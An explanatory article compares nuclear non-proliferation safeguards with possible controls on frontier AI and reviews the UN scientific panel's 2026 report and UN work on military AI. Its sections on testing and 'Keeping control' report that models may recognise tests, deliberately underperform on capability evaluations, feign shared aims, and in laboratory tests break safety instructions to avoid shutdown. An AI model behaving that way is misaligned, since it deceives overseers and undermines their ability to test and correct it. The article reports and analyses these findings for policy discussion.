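# International control of advanced AI: the nuclear non-proliferation model and the UN's reports on AI risk

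## How nuclear technology is controlled and how advanced AI is made

Governments, researchers and artificial intelligence (AI) companies have proposed international rules for the most capable AI systems, along with ways to verify compliance. Many of the proposals borrow from the controls on nuclear weapons, especially the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that civilian nuclear material is not used in weapons. United Nations bodies have begun to report on the risks of AI, with separate tracks for civilian and military uses.

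The nuclear control system relies on keeping count of two metals, uranium and plutonium. How much of that system could apply to AI depends on whether AI developers have anything that inspectors could count to the same effect.

### Non-proliferation, arms control and international control

Non-proliferation means keeping a dangerous technology from spreading to those who lack it. The standard example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Most of its members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their civilian nuclear plants.

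Arms control limits the weapons of states that already have them. In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and each sent inspectors to the other's bases to watch the destruction.

International control goes much further, because an international body itself owns, licenses or directly supervises the technology. The nuclear example is a failed plan from June 1946, when Bernard Baruch, the US delegate to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an authority that would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic energy, from the uranium mine onward, and license the harmless ones. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was running. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and insisted on keeping its Security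 Council veto over the punishment of violators.

Non-proliferation and arms control also require different kinds of checking. IAEA inspectors check whether a country is diverting civilian nuclear material to weapons. Under arms control treaties, governments check each other using negotiated protocols, which vary enormously. The INF Treaty allowed very intrusive visits, while the monitoring network of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty detects explosions from a distance. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda (2026) distinguishes checks within a state from checks between states, and complains that writers on AI tend to switch freely between the two.

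### The bargain in the NPT

Article IX of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, which the UN's disarmament office (UNODA) publishes in full, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five members meet that definition (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States). Every other member joins as a non-nuclear-weapon state, even if it has built a nuclear device since then.

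Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, non-nuclear-weapon states promise in Article II not to make or acquire nuclear weapons. In Article III they agree to accept IAEA safeguards (accounting, monitoring and inspection) on all nuclear material in their peaceful activities. In return, Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to civilian nuclear energy and commits all members to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information. The five nuclear-weapon states promise in Article I not to pass on nuclear weapons or help others build them. Article VI requires every member, including these five, to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament and an end to the arms race.

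One side of this exchange is much firmer than the other. Article III requires inspections in the states without nuclear weapons, while Article VI sets no deadline and provides for no inspections. The treaty does not require safeguards in the five nuclear-weapon states, but they accept some under voluntary agreements, in which the state lists eligible facilities and the IAEA picks from the list. Any amendment needs the consent of all five. Any member may leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests.

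One clause of Article III bars members from supplying nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to process it, to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless the material will be under safeguards. Exporting countries turned this rule into lists of controlled goods. The Zangger Committee, which began meeting in 1971, drew up a "trigger list" of goods whose export requires safeguards, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group later added dual-use goods, which have both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses. The controls on nuclear technology therefore cover equipment and know-how as well as nuclear material, but the inspectors' accounting covers only the material.

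### How much material, and how fast

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope a uranium bomb needs, so a state has to raise that share in an enrichment plant. Plutonium forms inside reactors, and a state has to separate it chemically from the spent fuel, a step called reprocessing. Both routes need large, specialised plants. A government that could secretly take weapons-usable material from its own civilian stocks would skip the hardest part of building a bomb.

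The IAEA's safeguards glossary (2022) defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount of nuclear material for which one cannot rule out the possibility of making an explosive device. For plutonium, it is 8 kilograms. For highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20 per cent uranium-235, it is 25 kilograms of the uranium-235 alone. ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026) puts Iran's stockpile at 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent. If all of it were enriched to 60 per cent, it would contain about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. The IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, said the stockpile might yield up to ten bombs.

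The inspectors' goal sets both a quantity of material to detect and a Timeliness requirement, which is to detect it early enough for other governments to act. The glossary therefore estimates how long a state would need to turn each form of material into finished metal components for a weapon.

| Starting material | Significant quantity | Time to finished metal components |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg plutonium | 7–10 days |
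| Highly enriched uranium metal | 25 kg uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| Pure compounds of plutonium or highly enriched uranium | as for the metal | 1–3 weeks |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in spent fuel | as for the metal | 1–3 months |
| Uranium below 20 per cent enrichment | 75 kg uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

These times assume that the cheating state has already built every workshop, rehearsed the process on dummy material, and assembled and tested the non-nuclear parts of the bomb. The shorter the time, the more often inspectors have to visit. More recently, the IAEA has also begun to estimate how long each state would need to complete every plausible path to weapons material, including those that use secret plants. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) reports that paths of two years or less count as "near term" and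 that short paths through sensitive material get the most inspection.

The 8-kilogram figure is a convention rather than a physical limit. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* traces the numbers to an advisory group that proposed them in 1977 as provisional guidelines for planning inspections. A bomb could also use less material than they specify. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (Moore, 2025) points out that the US Department of Energy works with 4 kilograms of plutonium. If the IAEA adopted that figure, it would have to inspect about twice as often on a budget that is already too small, so the number has become a political matter among its members. Still, everyone involved has a specific number to work from and can say what would follow from changing it.

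### Safeguards step by step

The process starts when a state declares a new nuclear facility to the IAEA, which it does as soon as it decides to build one. The state later supplies the design, which covers the layout, the form and quantity of the material, and the route the material will take through the plant. The IAEA uses the design to divide the site into "material balance areas", zones with measured entrances and exits. The operator periodically submits an itemised inventory for each zone. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes this inventory as giving the type, quantity, location and physical form of everything in the zone.

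Accounting comes next, and it works much like a shopkeeper's stocktaking. The books predict how much material a zone should hold, the operator measures how much it does hold, and the difference is "material unaccounted for":

$$\text{MUF} = (PB + X - Y) - PE$$

Here $PB$ is the inventory at the start of the period, $X$ everything that came in or that the plant produced, $Y$ everything that left or was lost, and $PE$ the measured inventory at the end. Where the material consists of whole items, such as sealed fuel assemblies, the result should be zero, and any other result needs an explanation. Plants that handle powders and liquids never reach zero, because no measurement is exact. The glossary lists an expected uncertainty for this balance of 0.2 per cent at an enrichment plant and 1 per cent at a plant that separates plutonium. At a plant that handled 8,000 kilograms of plutonium in a period,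 1 per cent is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. An operator could therefore hope to hide the removal of enough plutonium for a bomb within the normal measurement error.

Because accounts of nuclear material are not enough on their own, the IAEA also fits tamper-proof seals to containers and equipment and installs its own cameras. Inspectors then don't need to measure the same material again unless a seal is broken. In one recent year the IAEA had 25,600 seals in place and maintained 1,414 cameras, with 230,754 significant quantities of nuclear material under safeguards.

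Inspectors then visit. According to the IAEA Bulletin (2007), they audit the plant's records against what the state has reported, verify the inventory, service the seals and cameras, and take samples. They cannot measure everything, so they choose items at random, and the glossary has a formula for how many:

$$n = N\left(1 - \beta^{1/D}\right)$$

$N$ is the number of items, $\beta$ the acceptable chance of missing a diversion, and $D$ the number of items a cheat would have to empty to collect one significant quantity. Suppose a store holds 100 canisters, each containing 2 kilograms of plutonium. A cheat needs four of them to collect 8 kilograms. An inspector who wants a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one of the four has to measure 53. The calculation works only if the minimum amount a cheat needs is known, so it also depends on the 8-kilogram figure.

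Environmental sampling can expose work that never appeared in the records. An inspector wipes a wall or a machine with ultra-clean cotton, and a laboratory checks the cotton for particles of uranium or plutonium a few thousandths of a millimetre across. The laboratory can tell from the isotopes in a single particle what a plant has handled and whether that matches its declaration. The method is so sensitive that inspectors swipe their own hands and clothing before they go in, in case they have carried particles from the previous site.

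All these measures started with places that the state itself had declared. Discoveries in Iraq and North Korea in the early 1990s showed that this was a weakness. According to the IAEA, its board approved the Model Additional Protocol in May 1997, which states may add to their safeguards agreements. A state that adopts it reports on more of its nuclear industry, including uranium mines, and gives inspectors access to more places. According to the Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*, inspectors give 24 hours' notice before visiting a location that the state has not declared, and as little as two hours' notice for some inspections at declared facilities.

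The protocol allows the agency to reach a broader conclusion about a state's nuclear material. For 2024, the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material had remained in peaceful activities in 75 of the 137 states that had both a comprehensive agreement and a protocol in force. For nearly all the others, and for 31 states without a protocol, it could confirm this only for the material they had declared. To reach these conclusions, it carried out more than 3,000 checks at over 1,300 sites that year. Progress is slow. In a 2026 statement to the agency's board, the EU's diplomatic service still counted 75 states with the broader conclusion and 63 under evaluation (EEAS, 2026).

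IAEA safeguards can detect a possible violation, but governments decide how to respond. *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* describes the procedure in the IAEA's statute: inspectors report to the director general, who passes the report to the Board of Governors, made up of 35 member states. If the board finds that the state has broken its agreement, it must report this to the UN Security Council and General Assembly. VCDNP (2022), a research centre in Vienna, counted six such findings up to that year. The board found Iran in non-compliance in June 2025 but referred it to the Security Council only in September 2026, by 23 votes. ABC News considered sanctions unlikely because Russia and China hold vetoes.

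### How a developer makes a frontier model

"Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, the kind behind assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Such a model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text (or images, or sound), breaks it into small units called tokens, and computes which token should come next. Billions of adjustable numbers called weights determine the answer, and nobody writes them by hand.

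Making advanced AI requires specialised chips that perform many simple multiplications and additions at the same time. Very few companies can produce them. Nvidia, an American firm, designs most of them, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates them, and the most advanced factories depend on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Developers install the chips by the thousand in data centres, the largest of which use as much electricity as a city. Krawec lists what an inspector would find in a data centre, including the AI chips, ordinary processors to direct them, circuit boards, memory, storage, networking hardware and cooling systems.

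Training begins with random weights. Software running on the chips gives the model a passage of text, has it predict each next token, and measures how wrong the predictions were. It then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would make them less wrong, and repeats the process with the next passage. After trillions of tokens, the model has learned grammar, facts, programming languages and a fair amount of reasoning, because all of these help with prediction. Developers then train it further on examples of good answers, on people's ratings, and on problems with checkable solutions, such as mathematics and code. This later training makes the model a usable assistant, and it has taken a growing share of the effort.

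One can estimate the arithmetic. A single operation on two numbers is one FLOP, and a common rule of thumb for the prediction phase is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $C$ is the total number of FLOP, $N$ the number of weights and $D$ the number of tokens. A model with 100 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens of text needs about $9 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. A good chip of the 2022 generation could do about $10^{15}$ operations a second, of which a well-run data centre might get 40 per cent in practice. Ten thousand such chips would finish the job in 26 days, and a single one in about seven centuries.

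Chip speed has a confusingly similar name, FLOPS, for operations *per second*. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) explain the difference in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, and caution that raw speed overstates what a cluster can do if its memory cannot feed the chips fast enough or the links between chips are slow. Ten thousand chips spread across ten thousand offices, for example, would not work as a training cluster. "Compute" means all this processing power, whether it is used to train models or to run them.

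The end product is a file. At two bytes per weight, the example model takes up 200 gigabytes, which fits easily on a pocket-sized portable drive. Anyone who has the file and the modest amount of software that goes with it can run the model, or train it further for purposes its maker never intended.

Running a model takes far less computing than training it. Each new token takes about two FLOP per weight, so an answer of a thousand tokens from the example model needs about $2 \times 10^{14}$ FLOP, less than a ten-billionth of the training run. One server with eight chips can do it. But serving hundreds of millions of users takes data centres full of chips, and so does running thousands of copies at once as agents, which carry out long tasks on their own. Models also tend to do better on hard problems when they use more computing on each one. A thief with the weights and one server would have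 the model's abilities, but only a small fraction of the work that its owner can get from it.

### What could an inspector count?

In advanced AI, the chips, the factories that make them, the buildings and the power supply are physical, while the training text, program code, researchers' methods and model weights are information. A nuclear programme also needs information, including bomb designs and enrichment know-how, but a state that has all of it cannot build a bomb without fissile material.

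Fissile material has several properties that help inspectors. Producing it takes rare and conspicuous plants, inspectors can weigh it to the gram, and it leaves traces on the walls of buildings where it is handled. Nuclear accounting is based on the fact that a kilogram diverted to a secret workshop is missing from the place it left. An AI model's weights lack this last property. A thief can copy the file and leave the original in place, so the same kind of accounting would not detect the theft.

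Chips are easier to account for. Few factories make them, each chip is in one place at a time, and a stolen chip leaves an empty slot. Al Ramiah and colleagues, who want governments to be able to halt large training runs, would attach controls to compute for this kind of reason, since developers need it and others can measure it. But a chip is closer to an enrichment centrifuge than to uranium, because it is a machine for producing the dangerous thing and it survives its use. The same chip can train a forbidden model one week and forecast the weather the next, so an inspector with a complete inventory of chips would not know what they had been used for. The inspector would want to count the work itself, the $9 \times 10^{24}$ operations, and some lawmakers have tried to set thresholds in those units. But better methods keep reducing the number of operations that a given ability requires,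 while a plutonium bomb needs about as much plutonium as it did when the advisers settled on 8 kilograms in 1977. The remaining question is whether making an AI model requires anything that nobody can do without and that an inspector would notice was missing.

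## What the UN's scientific reports say about AI risk

Before governments could inspect AI development, they would have to agree on basic facts, such as what the most capable models can do, who makes them and what could go wrong. In 2025 the UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel) to supply those facts. In its first report, on 1 July 2026, the UN Panel warned that nobody has a reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous AI systems. It proposed no treaty, agency or inspections, because the Assembly had told it not to prescribe policy.

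### A panel that may not recommend

The UN Panel produces only scientific assessments, which gather the existing research on a question and set out what scientists know, how sure they are and where they disagree. It does not issue recommendations, which advise somebody to act, or rules, which oblige them to. For example, "AI companies mostly test their own models" is an assessment, "governments should have outsiders test them" is a recommendation, and "no company may release a model before an outside test" would be a rule. Inspectors need a rule to work from, as the IAEA's inspectors have in Article III of the NPT.

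The UN General Assembly established the Panel through *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), usually known as resolution 79/325, which it adopted without a vote. The Panel's 40 members serve for three years "in their personal capacity", not as representatives of a government or an employer. Once a year they write a "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report that draws together existing research, and they can add shorter briefs on single topics. The Panel presents its report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of governments and others that the resolution also set up. Both the Panel and the Dialogue are limited to "the non-military domain".

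The Secretary-General proposes the Panel's members and the General Assembly appoints them. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, none may work for the UN, and all candidates must disclose conflicts of interest. Secretary-General António Guterres chose the 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates, according to the Inquirer, a Philippine newspaper. The Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against, according to the United Nations. The US delegate said that the United States would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence, and objected that the selection had lacked transparency. The Panel nevertheless includes two Americans, along with two members from China and one from Russia. Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a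 journalist from the Philippines.

### Capabilities, and the trouble with measuring them

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met in March 2026 and had about three months to produce its *Preliminary Report*. The report represents what the members call a broad consensus, and no member has to endorse every point. According to a UN transcript, Ressa told reporters at the launch that the report was the floor of the members' concern and not the ceiling, because the most contested findings needed the most evidence and negotiation.

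The Panel's first finding is that AI capabilities are advancing faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern them. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions that experts wrote to be too hard for AI, the top score rose from 8 to 45 per cent in 16 months. On FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, it rose from 19 per cent in January 2025 to 88 per cent in 2026. The Panel also cites an estimate that the length of certain software tasks AI agents can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need, doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, that length grows three- to eightfold in the year between the Panel's reports.

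Testing is also getting harder. Models may have seen the answers to a public test during training, so a high score can reflect memory. Many tests have also become too easy to separate a very capable model from a better one. More worryingly, the Panel says that some models can recognise when someone is testing them. A model that can also deceive could deliberately do badly on a test for dangerous abilities, either on its own account or because somebody had instructed it to. IAEA inspectors have had to deal with deceitful operators, but not with nuclear material that could itself deceive them.

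People outside the AI companies also have little information about the safety of advanced models. Developers largely design the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mostly receive only the results that developers choose to share. Several leading companies have begun to hold back models that exceed certain risk thresholds, but they set those thresholds themselves and no outside body checks them. A nuclear plant would have similar oversight if its operator kept the plutonium accounts, decided how much missing plutonium mattered, and chose which canisters the inspector could weigh.

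Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, apply this complaint to the Panel itself, whose claims about capabilities rely heavily on evidence from developers and organisations close to them. They add that the Panel never explains how it corrects for this. The objection is weaker for the estimate of task lengths, because METR, the non-profit behind it, does not build models. It is stronger for the Panel's account of how well AI can find security flaws in software, which draws largely on what the developer Anthropic published about its own model, Mythos. Even that account has some outside support. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026 with the help of such models, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025.

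### Keeping control

The Panel states that there are no reliable methods for retaining control over highly autonomous systems. The concern is mainly about agents, because they work with little human oversight. There is no scientific guarantee that an agent will follow its instructions, and the Panel sees growing evidence that some already violate them. In laboratory tests, AI systems have broken their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Current oversight works poorly on a model that hides its abilities or pretends to share its developer's aims, because it usually relies on testing the model, and such a model would behave well in the test.

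The Panel adds that developers increasingly use AI to build AI. They reportedly use it to write 75 per cent of their new code, and some forecasters expect the resulting feedback to speed up progress and make AI even harder to control. Bengio told reporters he was agnostic about how far this would go, but he thought a rapid acceleration was plausible and that societies were unprepared for it.

The Panel supports some of these claims better than others. The laboratory cases show that models can resist a shutdown, but they are little evidence of how often models would do so in ordinary use. The claim that no reliable method of control exists is easier to defend, since a single proven method would refute it and no one has produced one. However, the Panel's chapter on governance supports this claim with only one reference, a theoretical paper that Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues published in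 2015, years before the systems in question were built.

### The evidence dilemma

Governments that act on AI risks before the evidence is clear may burden a useful technology to prevent a harm that never comes, but if they wait for better evidence, the harm may be irreversible by the time they have it. The Panel calls this the "evidence dilemma". At the launch, Bengio advised choosing policies that would hold up in several possible futures, including one in which AI progress stops next month and one in which it accelerates.

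When Baruch presented his plan in 1946, atomic bombs had already destroyed two cities, so the governments negotiating over nuclear weapons did not need a panel to establish that the danger was real. By contrast, the worst outcomes the Panel describes for AI have not happened. Its members agree that the gap between capabilities and the management of risk "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", but they give no probability or date.

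### Who has the computing power

The Panel's figures on concentration are probably its most useful for anyone considering inspections. In 2025, the United States had 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI supercomputers, China had 15 per cent and the rest of the world had 10 per cent. The survey covers only known machines, so it would miss a secret one. US institutions produced 59 notable AI models that year, Chinese institutions 35 and all others 13, with private firms producing 91 per cent of the total. Chip supply is even more concentrated, with Nvidia, TSMC and ASML each holding at least 80 per cent of the world market for their step in the supply chain.

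The Panel sees this mainly as a problem of power and fairness. A few firms and governments make decisions that affect everyone, while most countries depend on systems they can't build, inspect or audit. According to UN figures the Panel cites, 118 countries take no part in the main discussions on AI governance. The same concentration could make an inspection regime easier to set up, since an agreement between two countries would cover nine-tenths of the computing power in the survey. However, one of the two, the United States, voted against the appointment of the Panel's members.

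### Forty kinds of instrument

The Panel also counted over 40 types of existing governance instrument, from binding laws to technical standards and voluntary commitments by companies. It found them fragmented and mostly at the level of the individual company. Few come with any measurement of what they achieve in practice. Some have no measuring tools at all, and others record only inputs. The Panel warns that governance may become symbolic without better measurement.

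Tucker and colleagues think the Panel has been unfair to laws already in operation, such as the EU's AI Act and China's binding rules on algorithms. Having little evidence that an instrument works does not show that it fails. They worry that if governments come to see existing law as unfit for frontier models, they will act at their own discretion instead. As an example, they cite the export-control order that the US Department of Commerce used in June 2026 to make Anthropic disable two models worldwide. The department reversed itself 18 days later. But their argument does not establish whether the instruments reduce harm, which was the Panel's question.

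### What the Panel leaves out

The Panel lists biological and chemical misuse among the subjects on which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions. Studies suggest that AI is steadily lowering the expertise a person needs to develop and deploy a bioengineered agent, but researchers poorly understand how large the danger is and under what conditions it could lead to a deliberately caused pandemic. They understand the risk of chemical misuse poorly too. A non-proliferation regime depends on some shared judgement of which capability must not spread, and help with making biological weapons would be an obvious candidate. On the Panel's evidence, governments can't yet say how much of that help a given model provides.

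That gap concerns misuse by private groups. The Panel's mandate excludes all military uses of AI, including autonomous weapons and military programmes to make chemical or biological weapons, which UN disarmament bodies handle separately. This boundary is awkward because many abilities have both civilian and military uses. The Panel describes at length how a model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that would let a remote attacker crash a machine. Hackers, the companies they target and armies could all use such an ability, but the Panel can discuss only the first two.

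The Panel also does not propose a treaty, a licensing system, a limit on training or a corps of inspectors. At the launch, an Al Jazeera reporter asked why it had not recommended an international body to examine new models before release, given that the US government had just reinstated the two Anthropic models. Bengio replied that recommendations were not the Panel's role. Ressa said the Panel's restraint made the report usable in Washington, Beijing and Manila.

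The members did not always keep to this. They write that legal incentives "are needed" to make companies develop safer systems, that coordinated international action on shared standards could prevent a race to the bottom, and that a UN-based platform is a "promising option" for regular talks between developers, governments and scientists. These are effectively recommendations for talks and common standards, but none of them would give an inspector a right of entry.

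### Reports that did consider an agency

The idea for the Panel came from an earlier group, the Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI, as Minkara of the UN's information centre in Washington notes. That body was free to give advice, and its 2024 report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, recommended a scientific panel, a policy dialogue, an exchange on technical standards, a fund to help poorer countries and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat. Its members also considered an international AI agency but did not recommend one. The report said that if the risks became more serious and more concentrated, states might need a stronger institution with powers to monitor, verify and enforce. It did not specify how serious the risks would have to become, or who would decide when they had reached that point.

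A smaller group of experts went further in May 2025. The Council of Presidents of the UN General Assembly, an association of the Assembly's former presidents, had asked them about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most mental tasks. In *Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* (2025), they proposed a global observatory for early warning, an international certification system, a UN framework convention and a feasibility study for a UN agency. They mentioned the IAEA as a possible model for the agency and added that governing AGI would be far more complex than governing nuclear energy. Bengio belonged to this group too. But the Council cannot bind the Assembly's current members, and the experts asked only for a study of an agency. Neither group needed government approval for its proposals.

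The *International AI Safety Report* (2026) is easy to confuse with the UN Panel's report, and Bengio chairs both, but it isn't a UN document. It grew out of the AI summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in 2023, and the UK government published the first full edition in January 2025, before the Paris summit. Like the UN Panel, its writers assess evidence and leave policy to governments. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises a private discussion among policy experts who saw the two reports converging on the same concerns, including biosecurity, cyberattacks, deepfakes and disruption of the labour market. Both reports also describe gaps in how developers measure and reduce risks before release.

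The UN Panel cites the *International AI Safety Report* for the evidence dilemma, for the dependence of safety on developers' goodwill and for the weakness of existing governance instruments, so this agreement between the two is not independent confirmation. The UN Panel does have a wider membership, with scientists from all five of the UN's regional groups, and the General Assembly appointed it.

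### The Global Dialogue in Geneva

The Panel presented its report to the first Global Dialogue on 6 and 7 July 2026. The organisers invited all 193 UN members, and 163 sent delegations, including more than 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Guterres called for a global system to govern AI. The EU's representative stressed the need for a credible, independent scientific baseline. The United States sent an adviser from the White House's science office, who spoke about AI adoption and economic growth.

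The meeting produced no negotiated text. Its co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, summarized what they had heard, and the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four points on which they saw "emerging convergence": AI holds great promise if countries weigh its risks; countries differ widely in computing power, data and skills; human rights, and children in particular, need protection; and no government, company or institution can govern AI alone. Few governments, if any, would disagree with these points, and none of the four concerns limits on frontier AI or checks on who is building it.

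The consultations before the meeting help to explain why. They drew over 1,500 written submissions, and Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, meaning help for countries to develop and use their own AI. Most other groups put safety first. The majority of governments in Geneva were therefore more worried about missing out on AI than about having too much of it. The NPT dealt with a similar wish by promising civilian nuclear technology to states that gave up nuclear weapons, but nobody in Geneva asked governments to give up anything in return for the AI technology they requested.

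A second Dialogue will take place in New York in May 2027. The UN General Assembly's resolution gives the co-chairs the somewhat stronger task of holding consultations among governments and agreeing on "common understandings on priority areas". The resolution also lets the Assembly consider, at a review of its digital policy, whether the Panel and the Dialogue should continue.

### Can an agreed assessment move governments?

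At the launch, a journalist from the news agency AFP said to the co-chairs that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for the UN, had also largely confined itself to describing the science thirty years ago, and that in her view this hadn't worked. The IPCC's record is mixed. Its first report, published in 1990, helped bring governments to sign the UN's climate convention two years later. But agreement on the science did not make them accept the large costs of cutting emissions, and global carbon dioxide emissions have grown by more than half since then.

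Critics also expect politics to influence the science. This happens openly at the IPCC, where governments approve the summary line by line. Tucker and colleagues complain that readers cannot tell whether the UN Panel faces similar filtering, or how it chose its priorities. They note that its emphasis on frontier AI and catastrophic risk matches the research interests of some of its best-known members. The Panel names Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund as its donors but gives no amounts, and it has not published its members' declarations of interest. Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that four of the Panel's 40 members hold their main jobs at large US technology companies.

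Bengio replied that the danger of politics is exactly why the Panel makes no recommendations. He argued that mixing facts with preferences distorts the facts, as the wrangling over the IPCC's summaries has shown. Governments can argue about preferences in the Global Dialogue, and scientists who want to campaign can do so under their own names. The Panel also states that it had full discretion over the content of its report, which answers part of the criticism from Tucker and colleagues, but not their point about disagreement. The Panel's mandate is to document both where scientists agree and where they differ, but its report contains much more about where they agree. A government that doubts the risk of losing control of AI would learn little from the report about how many of the Panel's 40 members share that doubt, or why.

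The AI Panel's independence also means that no government has endorsed its findings, so any government can ignore them without contradicting itself. Oweke, at the Council on Foreign Relations, explains that governments help to define the IPCC's questions, review its drafts and approve its summaries, which slows the process but gives them a stake in the result. Developing countries wanted a modest link of this kind for the AI Panel, but richer countries refused. Independence does let the Panel work quickly, and a cycle of six or seven years, like the IPCC's, would be useless for a technology whose abilities can multiply several times in a year. Tanner and colleagues summarise a discussion in which experts doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much of substance unless the United States and China first cooperated on a specific issue.

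Governments signed the NPT in 1968 for their own security. Scientific advice mattered later, when advisers proposed in 1977 that IAEA inspectors use 8 kilograms of plutonium as the amount to look for. If governments agreed to limit frontier AI, they would need the UN Panel or a similar body to say which measurable property of a model or training run marks the point of danger. The Panel has not tried to name one, and it could not yet set a threshold from testing alone, because models may recognise a test and companies choose which results to share.

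## What UN disarmament bodies say about military AI

The General Assembly does most of its detailed work in six committees, and military AI belongs to the First Committee, which handles disarmament and international security. Unlike the UN Panel, the committee consists of governments and can recommend anything a majority will vote for, although its resolutions are not binding. The committee took up military AI late. Governments had previously discussed it in smaller groups outside the UN, according to UNODA's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*.

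### A report compiled from governments' replies

On 24 December 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/239, its first on military AI. The resolution affirmed that international law, including the laws of war, applies at every stage of a military AI system's life, and asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. In the First Committee, 165 states voted for the draft and only Russia and North Korea voted against it, according to the UN's *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*.

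The UN's disarmament office wrote to all member states in February 2025 and published the replies that arrived by 11 April in the UN's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications for international peace* (2025), usually cited by its document number, A/80/78. About eight of the report's 151 pages summarise what states wrote, and two give the Secretary-General's own conclusions. Thirty-one states and the European Union replied in time, including every nuclear-armed state except the United States and North Korea. Microsoft was the only company to reply.

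The summary attributes opinions to "several States" or to nobody in particular, so readers can't tell how many governments raised each danger it lists. Nobody tested the claims either. A/80/78 only compiles what governments chose to write, whereas the UN Panel weighs research.

The governments saw speed as the main advantage of military AI, since software can search surveillance data much faster than analysts. They also mentioned more precise attacks with fewer civilian casualties, better logistics, and machines that clear unexploded bombs in place of soldiers. Several suggested that AI could help verify arms control agreements.

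Speed is also at the top of their list of dangers. If both sides in a crisis use AI to decide faster, commanders have less time to notice a mistake, and a malfunction could start a fight that neither side wanted. Governments also worried about operators who trust the software too much, systems whose reasoning nobody can explain, an arms race, and armed groups getting the technology. They noted that no multilateral framework controls the spread of weapons that use AI. But the replies contained warnings against "discriminatory export control" and arbitrary international oversight, and the NPT system depends on export controls and oversight.

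Some governments wanted a binding agreement, some thought existing law was enough, and several opposed even voluntary norms of responsible use. Guterres concluded that humans must take any decision to use nuclear weapons and that machines with the power to kill at their own discretion are "politically unacceptable and morally repugnant". He also encouraged regional confidence-building measures, voluntary steps such as hotlines or advance notifications that reduce mistrust without limiting what anyone may build. He proposed no inspections, and his one formal recommendation was that states set up a "dedicated and inclusive process" to deal with military AI.

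The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), an autonomous institute in Geneva, published a more detailed plan in the same year. *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain and its Implications for International Peace* (Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues, 2025) sets out ten steps. One is a UN platform for regular dialogue, where states would agree on principles, develop them into voluntary norms and design confidence-building measures. Two concern regional organisations. The other seven are for governments to take at home, such as writing a national strategy, setting up review boards, training officers and updating the rules of engagement. An army that followed all seven would probably make fewer mistakes with AI, but its rivals would have to rely on its own account of whether it had followed them.

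### The votes of 1 December 2025

The Netherlands and South Korea proposed a follow-up, resolution 80/58, which called for three days of informal talks in Geneva and a factual summary of them. The Assembly adopted it by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. The UN's *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the opponents as Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States.

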